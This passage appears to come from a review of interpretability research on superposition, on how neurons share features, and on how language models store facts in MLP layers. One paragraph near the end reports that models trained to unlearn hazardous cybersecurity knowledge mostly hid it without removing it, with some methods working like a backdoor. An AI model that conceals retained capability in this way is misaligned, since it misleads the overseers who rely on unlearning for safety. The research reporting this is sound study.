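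The exact threshold depends on the details of the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through a version in which each feature is either 0 or 1. Sharing then gives an error of $2p^2$ and dropping one feature gives an error of $p$, so sharing is better when $p$ is below 1/2. The network in the survey guesses zero for the dropped feature. If it guessed the mean instead, the error from dropping would be $p - p^2$ and the threshold would fall to 1/3. In both versions, sharing is better for rare enough features, because its error shrinks as $p^2$ while the error from dropping a feature shrinks roughly as $p$. The survey also shows that sharing depends heavily on the ReLU, because the best purely linear reading of $h$ leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

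Another solution matters when features are common. Shi and colleagues describe a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the original paper, on the model without the constants $b$. If both features are common and important, the network may give both nearly the same weight, $1/\sqrt{2}$, and so store their sum. Each output is then half the sum, and the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as storing one feature and outputting the mean of the other. Without the constants, the network can't output a mean, so the sum beats both alternatives when $p$ is above 4/7. This code mixes the features, although mixing doesn't let the network represent more of them.

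### Fractions of a dimension

With more features and dimensions, the same trade-off produces geometric arrangements. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{(W_i \cdot W_j)^2}{\|W_i\|^4}$$

The sum $s_i$ measures how much the other features overlap with feature $i$. A feature at right angles to all the others has $s_i = 0$ and $D_i = 1$, and a feature in an opposite-signed pair has $s_i = 1$ and $D_i = 1/2$. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and found that the values clustered at a few fractions:

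| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In the triangle, any two directions are 120 degrees apart and have a dot product of −1/2. The ReLU removes this negative interference, so the network reconstructs a feature exactly when it is present alone. But the three directions add up to zero, so if all three features are present with equal strength, the hidden layer is the same as for an empty input. The pentagon fits five features into the same two dimensions, but neighbouring directions have a positive dot product of 0.31. The network therefore needs negative constants to suppress the interference, and longer directions to make up for the signal those constants remove.

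Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their model. The features of the model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* form one large, irregular group, which supports that suspicion.

The shapes also depend on the assumption that features occur independently. Elhage and colleagues found that the network put features that tend to occur together at right angles if it had room. With less room it placed them side by side, and with still less it merged them into a single direction. Features that never occur together tended to take opposite directions, where sharing adds no error. Real features are correlated, so the two-feature calculation probably overstates the error from sharing for features that rarely occur together and understates it for those that often do.

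### How a layer divides its capacity

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* also uses the fraction $D_i$ to measure a feature's capacity. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so the most important features each get a full dimension, a middle group shares dimensions, and the least important features get no capacity because they would benefit too little from it.

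Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each addition of capacity helps a feature less than the last. The network then does better to divide capacity among several features. When returns increase instead, it does better to represent one feature fully before starting on another, so each feature gets either full capacity or none.

The paper works this out for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs. Whether returns diminish depends on the kurtosis $k$ of the features, which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare large values. (It is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square, for features with mean zero.) A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and sharing occurs only above that value. The best capacity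 for feature $i$ is then

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3} \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 as 1. The number $\lambda$ is the importance at which a feature earns a full dimension, and it takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

If features are present with probability $p$ and equally likely to be $+c$ or $-c$ when present, their kurtosis is $1/p$, so sharing requires $p$ to be below 1/3. At $p = 1/4$, only features with an importance of at least two thirds of $\lambda$ get any capacity. At $p = 0.01$, a feature with half of $\lambda$ gets 0.49 of a dimension, one with a tenth gets 0.08, and only features below about a fiftieth get nothing. Rarer features therefore share neurons over a much wider range of importance.

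### A dimension is not yet a neuron

Neither model shows that a single neuron will respond to several features. The hidden layer of the first model is linear, so its axes are arbitrary. Multiplying $W$ by a rotation matrix $O$ leaves the product $W^\top W$ unchanged, because $(OW)^\top (OW) = W^\top W$, so the network computes the same function. A feature with a full dimension to itself could therefore lie along one axis or spread over all of them. The squaring network has the same symmetry, despite its nonlinear neurons, because it adds their outputs with equal weights. The total is the squared length of $Wx$, which a rotation doesn't change.

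Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes each hidden unit a neuron. This is the network in which neurons went from dedicated to shared as features became rarer. But the task didn't require the new ReLU. Whenever possible, training shifted the neurons into the range where a ReLU leaves numbers unchanged, so the network behaved like the linear version again. A fair test of whether neurons should be shared needs a task that the network can't do without the hidden ReLUs.

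### Computing with shared neurons

One such task is computing absolute values. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, a network can do this without sharing neurons between features if it has two neurons for each feature. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with fewer neurons than that, and the networks learned to share neurons when features were sparse. In one pattern they traced, a neuron that helps compute one feature's absolute value also wrongly raises the output for another feature. A second neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

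Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how far such sharing can go. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ on/off features, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can do this for one pair by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Using a separate neuron for each pair takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

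Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and makes it fire when at least two of them are present. To check whether A and B are both present, a later layer averages all the neurons connected to both. If both are present, all of those neurons fire. If A and C are present instead, only those that are also connected to C fire.

As an illustration, with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons for 1,000 features, and each neuron connects to each feature with a probability of 5 percent. An average pair of features then shares 25 neurons. The average activation of those neurons is at least 1 when both features are present, and about 0.05 when only one is present along with one feature from outside the pair. Provided that few features are present at once, the layer computes a usable answer for most of the 499,500 pairs with about a fiftieth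 of the neurons it would need if each pair had its own. Each neuron connects to about 50 features and takes part in about 1,225 pairs, so labelling it would be impractical.

Hänni and colleagues prove that this design works for every pair at once, with arbitrarily small error, and that the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of $\log m$. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$. But the guarantee is impressive only for enormous $m$. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula contains the eighth power of $\log m$, which is about 25 billion for a million features. For 1,000 features it is about 97 million, far more neurons than if each pair had its own.

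Errors would also build up if a network stacked many such layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate them with layers that reduce the errors. They sketch a proof that a network of width about $m^{2/3}$ can then imitate almost any deep logical circuit of width $m$ in which few features are active. It is uncertain whether language models contain such error correction, though *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites signs of it from experiments that disturb a model's activations.

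Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first limits on how far sharing can reduce the number of neurons needed. They consider a network design that can compute any list of $M$ pairwise ANDs, given the right weights. The weights must specify the list, which takes on the order of $M \log M$ bits because there are so many possible lists. A layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, $n$ must be at least on the order of $\sqrt{M \log M}$. Therefore, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ such ANDs.

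The same counting applies to a simpler task, putting $M$ features into a chosen order. Specifying one order of 1,000 features takes about 8,500 bits, so at 8 bits per weight the lower limit is a single layer of about 33 neurons. That limit leaves a lot of room for sharing, and Adler and Shavit construct networks that come close to it. For pairwise ANDs, their networks need about $\sqrt{M} \log M$ neurons and make no errors when at most two input features are present, although the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of features present.

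| Task | Neurons without sharing | Neurons that suffice with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Store which of $M$ features are present | $M$ | about $\log M$ |
| Compute any chosen list of $M$ pairwise ANDs | $M$ | about $\sqrt{M}$, and not many fewer |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of $m$ separate inputs | about $m^2/2$ | a power of $\log m$ |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of $m$ overlapping inputs | about $m^2/2$ | about $\sqrt{m}$ |

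The table leaves out constants, and the second and fourth rows also leave out logarithmic factors. All the savings assume that few features are present at a time. The last two rows are consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit because computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute.

A layer can thus store exponentially more features than it can compute. If it only passes information along, it could hold vastly more features than it has neurons, but its number of weights limits how many arbitrary new features it can compute. Even that limit allows many more features than neurons, so it is no reason to dedicate each neuron to one feature when neurons are scarce.

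### What small trained networks do

These proofs show that good shared codes exist, but they don't show that gradient descent finds them. Hänni and colleagues give one reason to think it might. In a wide enough layer with random weights, a suitable weighted sum can already read off the AND of any pair of features. Training therefore starts from a distributed code, though the network doesn't yet use those ANDs.

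*Compressed Computation* (2025) trained one-layer networks on the all-pairs task, with separate inputs and outputs and a narrow hidden layer. As the layer got wider, the networks spread each computation over as many neurons as possible, which lowered the error. In this task, at least, widening the layer doesn't immediately make individual neurons easier to interpret.

Another test is disputed. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like evidence of shared neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The design had accidentally mixed the features into one another's targets, and the network lowered its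 loss by fitting the mixture. Its advantage shrank as the researchers removed the mixing, and vanished when none was left.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and varied the loss. Each of the 100 features was present in 2 percent of inputs. Under squared error, the network computed half the features perfectly and ignored the other half. When the errors were raised to the power of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 instead, it computed all the features about equally well. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The loss was about 1/28 that of a network that computes only half the features.

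To test whether the pattern of neurons identifies the feature, the activation values that one feature produced were placed on another feature's neurons. In every pair tested, the strongest output was the feature whose neurons were used.

The two-feature calculation doesn't always predict what a trained network does. At 2 percent, it favours sharing by a factor of about 49, yet the network trained with squared error didn't share. One likely reason is that this network has no ReLU after its output weights, so nothing removes negative interference. Higher powers of the error make sharing more favourable because they penalise a few large errors more than many small ones, and ignoring a feature causes large errors. Cross-entropy also penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it may favour sharing for the same reason, but the experiment didn't include it.

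### Does sharing explain why wider models predict better?

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition is part of the reason. They trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' first model in which the $i$-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay, a part of the training rule that shrinks weights.

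With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most common features, and its loss came from the features it left out. In the ideal case, this loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the hidden width, so doubling the width would remove only 13 percent of it for $\alpha = 1.2$. When the training rule instead pushed the directions towards length 1, the network represented all the features in overlapping directions. The loss was lower at the same width, and doubling the width roughly halved it for a wide range of $\alpha$.

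The halving has a geometric explanation. When $m$ dimensions hold many more than $m$ directions, the squared dot product between two directions can't average much less than $1/m$, however the network arranges them. The interference that causes the loss therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the width.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the losses of four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Apart from a component that doesn't depend on size, the loss fell as model width to the power of −0.91, close to the predicted −1.

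Researchers choose the features in the toy model, but nobody has a list of a language model's features, so Liu and colleagues used vocabulary tokens instead. They took each token's direction from the matrix that turns the final residual stream into predictions. Shi and colleagues object that this doesn't test the intermediate layers, and that a matching exponent doesn't identify the cause. Also, the width Liu and colleagues studied is that of the residual stream, which has no neurons. The result is reasonable evidence that language models are short of dimensions, but only indirect evidence about MLP neurons.

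A follow-up, *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), looks at the whole network. The team trained small language models in 152 combinations of depth, width and size. They measured how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its inputs, and how much the responses to different inputs overlap. Among models of equal size, from 10 million parameters upwards, those with smaller and less overlapping responses had a lower loss, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. Because the measure combines strength and overlap, it can't separate the harm from interference from other reasons why a model might react too strongly to its input.

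## Does a fact get its own neuron?

Facts are good candidates for sharing neurons. A language model can reproduce many facts, each relevant to a tiny share of text, and two facts about different people are rarely relevant at the same token. Sharing therefore causes little interference, while giving each fact its own neuron would require a very large number of neurons.

### What a neuron costs

In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, a plain neuron has an input weight and an output weight for each entry, or 8,192 weights in total. If the neuron encodes only which of 200 equally likely cities one person was born in, it stores $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, or about a thousandth of a bit per weight.

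Trained models store far more than that. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how much of the information the models learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

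At these rates, the weights of one neuron could pay for thousands of birth cities:

| Bits per parameter | Birth cities per plain neuron | Birth cities per gated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (each fact seen 100 times) | 1,070 | 1,610 |
| 2 (each fact seen 1,000 times) | 2,140 | 3,220 |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 3,860 | 5,790 |

A gated neuron has capacity for more facts because it has two sets of input weights. The measured rates are averages over whole models, including the attention layers, so the table doesn't mean that any one neuron holds 2,140 facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models still reached about 2 bits per parameter without any MLP layers, provided they saw each fact 1,000 times. But the gap is so large that a model with one neuron per fact would waste nearly all of its capacity.

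Real models also have too few neurons to give each fact its own. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues the effect of every neuron in the language model Qwen3-8B, lists 442,368 neurons, 12,288 in each of 36 layers. Storing ten facts about each of 44,000 people, places and books would take nearly all of them, leaving few for grammar or arithmetic, and English Wikipedia has about seven million articles. If each neuron held one birth city, the model's neurons would together store about 420 kilobytes, using roughly 5.4 billion weights. At 2 bits per weight, the same weights could hold 1.4 billion birth cities.

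Having one neuron per answer, instead of one per fact, would take far fewer neurons and still keep each one readable. A "born in Paris" neuron would fire for everyone born in Paris, and 200 such neurons would cover all the cities. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a neuron with $d$ adjustable input weights can usually split almost $2d$ randomly placed points into any two groups. With 4,096 input weights, each city's neuron could therefore pick out the people born there from about 8,000 people, which comes to roughly 40 facts per neuron. The true figure is higher, because a group containing only one person in 200 is easier to separate than an arbitrary half.

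### Storing many facts in the same weights

Theorists usually model a distributed store of facts as an associative memory, which links pairs of vectors. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) calculated how much such a memory can hold. In their model, each subject $x$ has a vector $e_x$ and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$, all random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions.

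To store the fact that France's capital is Paris, take the matrix $u_{\text{Paris}} \, e_{\text{France}}^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th entry of the Paris vector times the $j$-th entry of the France vector. Multiplying this matrix by the France vector gives the Paris vector, because $e_{\text{France}} \cdot e_{\text{France}} = 1$. To store more facts, add their matrices together:

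$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} \, e_x^\top$$

Here $f(x)$ is the right answer for subject $x$. Now suppose the memory holds two facts, about France and Japan. Multiplying by the France vector gives

$$W e_{\text{France}} = u_{\text{Paris}} + (e_{\text{Japan}} \cdot e_{\text{France}}) \, u_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The second term is noise. With 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, so the result is the Paris vector plus a small multiple of the Tokyo vector. The model scores each possible answer by the dot product of that answer's vector with this result, and picks the answer with the highest score. Paris scores about 1, and Tokyo about 0.02.

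With $N$ facts, every other fact adds a little noise to each score. Each contribution is the product of two small dot products, so its typical size is $1/d$. The contributions have random signs and largely cancel, which leaves total noise of about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The following estimates are for 4,096 dimensions and a different answer for each subject:

| Facts stored | Typical noise in a score | Highest score among the wrong answers |
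|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 1.2 |

The right answer scores about 1, so the memory works well with 100,000 facts and mostly fails with a million. If the subject vectors were all at right angles, other subjects would add no noise, but the memory could hold only 4,096 facts, one for each dimension. Allowing a small overlap raises the capacity from about $d$ to about $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. The matrix has $d^2$ weights, so capacity grows nearly in proportion to the number of weights.

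The guarantee in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) is much more conservative than these estimates. It requires $d^2$ to be much larger than $N (\log N)^4$, which means a width of over 40,000 for 100,000 facts. When Nichani and colleagues trained such memories with cross-entropy loss, $d^2$ only had to grow in proportion to $N \log N$ for the memories to recall at least 99 percent of their facts.

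The result also depends on every subject having a different answer. If thousands of people were born in Paris, each of them adds noise to the Paris score at full strength, whereas the noise from people born elsewhere is multiplied by a second small dot product. Simple sums therefore store birth cities less efficiently than they store facts with unique answers.

### Every fact in every neuron

Nichani and colleagues prove a similar result for an MLP layer, which has neurons, unlike the matrix $W$. A layer with $m$ neurons has $2md$ weights and can store a number of facts nearly proportional to $md$. Each additional neuron thus lets the layer store about $d$ more facts, again apart from logarithmic factors.

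In the simplest version of their construction, the neurons have random input weights $w_i$. Neuron $i$ then gets the output vector

$$v_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_x u_{f(x)} \, h_k(w_i \cdot e_x)$$

where $h_k$ is a fixed polynomial of degree $k$. Every answer contributes to the output vector of every neuron, by an amount that depends on how the neuron's input weights line up with the subject. When a subject comes in, the neurons' outputs add up to approximately

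$$\sum_{x'} u_{f(x')} \, (e_x \cdot e_{x'})^k$$

The right answer keeps a coefficient of 1, but the polynomial shrinks the noise from other subjects. A dot product of 1/64 becomes 1/4,096 for $k=2$ and about 1/262,000 for $k=3$, so many more facts fit. (The full proof uses a more complicated version.)

A layer built this way would be impossible to interpret by looking at one neuron at a time. Each output vector is a sum of thousands of unrelated answers, and no neuron matters much to any particular fact. Deleting a neuron would slightly increase the noise in all of those answers.

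Gradient descent can easily learn stores of this kind. If the matrix memory is trained on the loss $-\sum_x u_{f(x)}^\top W e_x$, which falls as the right answers' scores rise, the gradient for one fact is $-u_{f(x)} e_x^\top$. A single step from zero weights therefore adds exactly the matrix that stores the fact. Each fact changes nearly every weight, and the update rule doesn't reserve any weight for a particular fact. Nichani and colleagues contrast this with earlier constructions that store $N$ labels in only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters. Those constructions need about $\sqrt{N}$ bits of precision in each parameter, so they save no bits overall, and training can't find them at realistic precision.

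The team also studied a small transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Its input contains a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to output the answer. They prove that perfect accuracy is possible if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights grows almost in proportion to the number of facts. Attention can therefore store facts in place of the MLP neurons, which agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found when they removed the MLP layers.

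In a simplified version of this model, the answers were learned in two stages. The model first learned which answers go with the relation, which is knowledge that many facts share. At this stage, which the authors call "hallucination", it would answer a question about France's capital with a capital, but not necessarily the right one. It then learned which capital belongs to which country.

The later paper *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) inserted MLPs constructed to store facts into one-layer transformers and compared them with MLPs trained by gradient descent. When the transformer had to use at least 99 percent of the facts, the size each kind of MLP needed grew in a similar way with their number. But the more facts an MLP of a given size held, the harder they were for the transformer to use. How sharply an MLP's output changed with its input predicted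 this difficulty. A plausible reason is that the subject vector in a transformer varies slightly from one sentence to the next, and an MLP that holds many facts for its size can turn a small difference into a wrong answer.

The researchers also replaced a transformer's whole MLP with one that held different facts. The transformer then output the new facts, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3 percent. A set of facts can therefore be easy to replace even when no single neuron holds any of them. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) improved the construction so that the right answer outscores the runner-up by the widest possible margin, with guarantees for any arrangement of subject and answer vectors. Its analysis covers only constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers. These results show that distributed stores are efficient and usable, but a trained language model might store facts differently.

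### Knowledge neurons

An early study of a trained model seemed to find that a few neurons hold each fact. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues (2022) gave the language model BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the right answer, and kept the neurons that contributed across several wordings of the same fact. This left an average of about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of nearly 37,000 in the model.

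Switching these knowledge neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. A fall of 29 percent turns a probability of 0.50 into about 0.36, which is often still the highest of any word. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, also shared more than one knowledge neuron on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none, so some of the neurons probably represented the relation.

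Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar and found small groups of neurons for patterns such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun. Changing those neurons also shifted the probabilities, but often not enough to change the model's answer. Niu and colleagues concluded that the method finds neurons that promote certain words, and that these neurons aren't necessarily where the model stores a fact.

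Editing a model doesn't show whether a fact has its own neuron. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced which layers mattered most for recalling a fact, but this barely helped predict which layer was best to edit to change it. A successful edit can add a strong new association that overrides the old one, wherever the old one is stored.

### The athletes' sports

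In 2023 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to work out what each neuron contributes when a language model stores facts across many neurons. They studied one narrow task in Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. The model had to complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

Names make a good test because the model must combine tokens before it can recall facts about a person. "Adam" and "Smith" each belong to many people, and only the pair identifies the economist. The team found that early attention layers copy information about an athlete's first name to the surname's position. Five MLP layers then turn the combination into a representation of the athlete. After these layers, a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries was enough to determine the athlete's sport.

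The team couldn't explain how the neurons do this. No small set of neurons or single layer did the lookup. The answer improved gradually over the five layers, and cutting the connections between them damaged it, so the layers weren't five independent copies of the same table. Their best guess was that there isn't much more structure to find. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network that looks up his sport may not pass through any meaningful intermediate step. They also trained small models to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, and those were no easier to interpret.

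The athletes' sports alone need little storage. Recording which of three sports an athlete plays takes at most 1.6 bits, so 1,500 athletes take about 2,400 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 1,200 weights, less than a quarter of the weights of a single neuron in this model, and the five layers contain about 51,000 neurons. A lack of room for the sports therefore doesn't explain why the model spread them so widely. More likely, the same neurons also store many other facts about many other names, and the team was looking at only a small part of what they store.

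The study's narrow task also leaves open how the model uses the information once it has found it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined that stage with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some parts of the model promoted things connected with the Colosseum, including Rome and Italy, regardless of the question, while others promoted country names regardless of the subject. The model answered "Italy" because both groups promoted it. Neither contribution contained the whole fact, but each was easy to describe.

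### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap apply this approach to single neurons. They examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream, then test its role by switching it off or moving its output to another layer. Earlier researchers had mostly labelled a neuron by the texts that activate it.

A neuron's output vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so it needs translating into words. Comparing it directly with the vectors the model uses to score tokens would ignore how later layers transform the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap therefore use the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J stands for Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of small changes in one vector on another.

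To build the lens for a layer, researchers nudge the residual stream there and record how the final layer's output changes. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, averaging the response over many prompts and positions gives a matrix $J_\ell$, the typical influence of layer $\ell$ on the output. The remaining steps, which *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* lists, are the model's own final rescaling and the matrix $W_U$ that turns the result into a score for each token. For a neuron with output vector $v$, the reading is

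$$\text{scores} = W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell \, v)$$

The neuron typically promotes the tokens with the highest scores. When its activation is negative, the scores for $-v$ apply instead. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, the lens scores can differ from a neuron's actual effect in an unusual context.

The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer shows why the output is worth reading. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the relevant reading is that of $-v$, which is "John". An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name, but judged by its output, it is a neuron for one answer, much like the imagined "born in Paris" neuron.

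Shone and Dunlap then find that making the model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so most facts don't depend on a single one. The number of neurons depends on the lead of the right answer as well as on how widely the model has spread the fact. Suppose twelve neurons each add one point to the right answer, and the runner-up has five points. Switching off seven neurons only produces a tie, so it takes an eighth to change the answer.

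But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap call facts distributed but still readable. They describe recall as following several interpretable paths. A fact about a French city might use neurons for France, for cities and for the city's name, each of which is also used for many other facts. On this account, a model usually assembles a fact from reusable neurons for related concepts, rather than giving it a neuron of its own or spreading it across neurons that have no individual meaning.

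Finding related concepts is evidence against the kind of store Nichani and colleagues constructed, at least for the neurons Shone and Dunlap traced. In that construction, a neuron's output vector is a sum of thousands of unrelated answers, so the lens's reading would look random even when the neuron helped with the fact in question. The method may partly account for the finding. A neuron whose removal makes "Paris" less likely was promoting "Paris" in that prompt, so a tool that reads which words a neuron promotes will tend to return something related. The lens reduces this bias by averaging over many other prompts.

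It is weaker evidence about how the model connects a particular person to the right neurons. Readable neurons for France and Paris can't by themselves determine that a certain chemist was born in Paris. Some weights have to make the chemist's name activate those neurons, and those weights have to contain the 7.6 bits for the birth city. A neuron with a perfectly clear output may still have thousands of such arbitrary links in its input weights.

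That could reconcile the result with the failure to decode the athletes' sports. Nanda's team studied early layers, which turn a name into a representation of a person. The "John" neuron is in layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where the model raises the probability of a specific word. The early layers may look up a name in an unreadable way even if the later neurons that use the result are readable. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't test this directly.

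Attempts to remove knowledge from models give some further evidence. Shone and Dunlap also examined language models that others had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model to see how each method lowered the model's scores and whether the facts were still there. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and some seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Training may block recall because that is easier than erasing a fact from neurons that many other facts rely on, which would damage those facts too.

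## Can training miss single-feature neurons even when there is room for them?

The arguments for mixed neurons so far mostly depend on a shortage of neurons. But mixed neurons can also form in a layer with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, if the small steps of gradient descent don't lead from the random starting weights to that arrangement.

### Neurons that rarely fire learn slowly

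Take a ReLU neuron with input weights $w$, a constant $b$ and an output vector $v$. Let $h$ be the residual stream that the neuron reads, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream after the layer. For one token, the neuron's gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} (g \cdot v)\, h & \text{if } w \cdot h + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = a\, g$$

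If the neuron is off, its activation $a$ is zero. Both gradients are then zero, and the token doesn't change the neuron at all.

Suppose each training step uses 16,384 tokens, and a neuron fires on one token in a million. On average it fires once every $1{,}000{,}000 / 16{,}384 \approx 61$ steps. Over 100,000 steps it fires about 1,640 times, while a neuron that fires on 1 percent of tokens fires that many times in ten steps.

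Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's steps by the typical size of its recent gradients. This helps neurons that rarely get a learning signal. With common settings, and if all signals have the same size and direction, a neuron that gets a signal once every 61 steps learns about an eighth as fast as one that gets a signal at every step. Under plain gradient descent, it would learn a sixty-first as fast.

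At the start of training, with random weights and a constant of zero, a neuron fires on about half of all tokens, so it gets frequent updates and common features dominate its gradient. To detect only a rare feature, it has to stop firing for nearly everything else, and then it learns slowly. A neuron that responds to a hundred equally rare features fires a hundred times as often, but each feature still provides only one signal every 61 steps. Sharing a neuron therefore keeps it in use but doesn't speed up learning of any one feature, unless the features have something in common.

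Jermyn and colleagues trained small networks to recover 512 features from 64 mixtures. In some runs, the rarest feature was about 955 times rarer than the most common one. The number of single-feature neurons in these runs kept rising well after the loss had levelled off, probably because the network was still learning features too rare to affect the loss much. Stopping training when the loss levels off could therefore leave a network with fewer single-feature neurons than it would eventually have had.

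A neuron can also stop learning. If a large step makes $b$ so negative that the neuron fires on no token, its gradient is zero, and it stays dead unless something else changes, such as earlier layers shifting its input or weight decay shrinking $b$ back towards zero. Smooth nonlinearities such as GELU make permanent death less likely, because they let some gradient through when a neuron's input is slightly negative. Dead neurons are a particular problem when researchers force a language model to keep most of its neurons off.

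### Two features on one neuron by accident

Slow learning can delay the formation of a single-feature neuron. Random starting weights can also lead two features to share a neuron even when others are free. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024).

The setup is a variant of the compression model from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each input contains exactly one of $n$ features, and the hidden layer has $m \ge n$ neurons. The network has a ReLU on its outputs but none on its hidden layer, so hidden activations can be negative. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total size of the activations, which favours using few neurons.

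Let $W_i$ be the list of weights that connect feature $i$ to the $m$ neurons. The team's earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes how training changes these weights. Leaving out constant factors, the rate of change is

$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = (1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,W_i \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)\,W_j \;-\; \lambda\,\text{sign}(W_i)$$

The term $(1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,W_i$ lengthens $W_i$ until it has length 1, the length required to reproduce the feature at full strength. The sum pushes the feature away from others that point in a similar direction. The penalty term shrinks every weight at the same speed, whatever its size.

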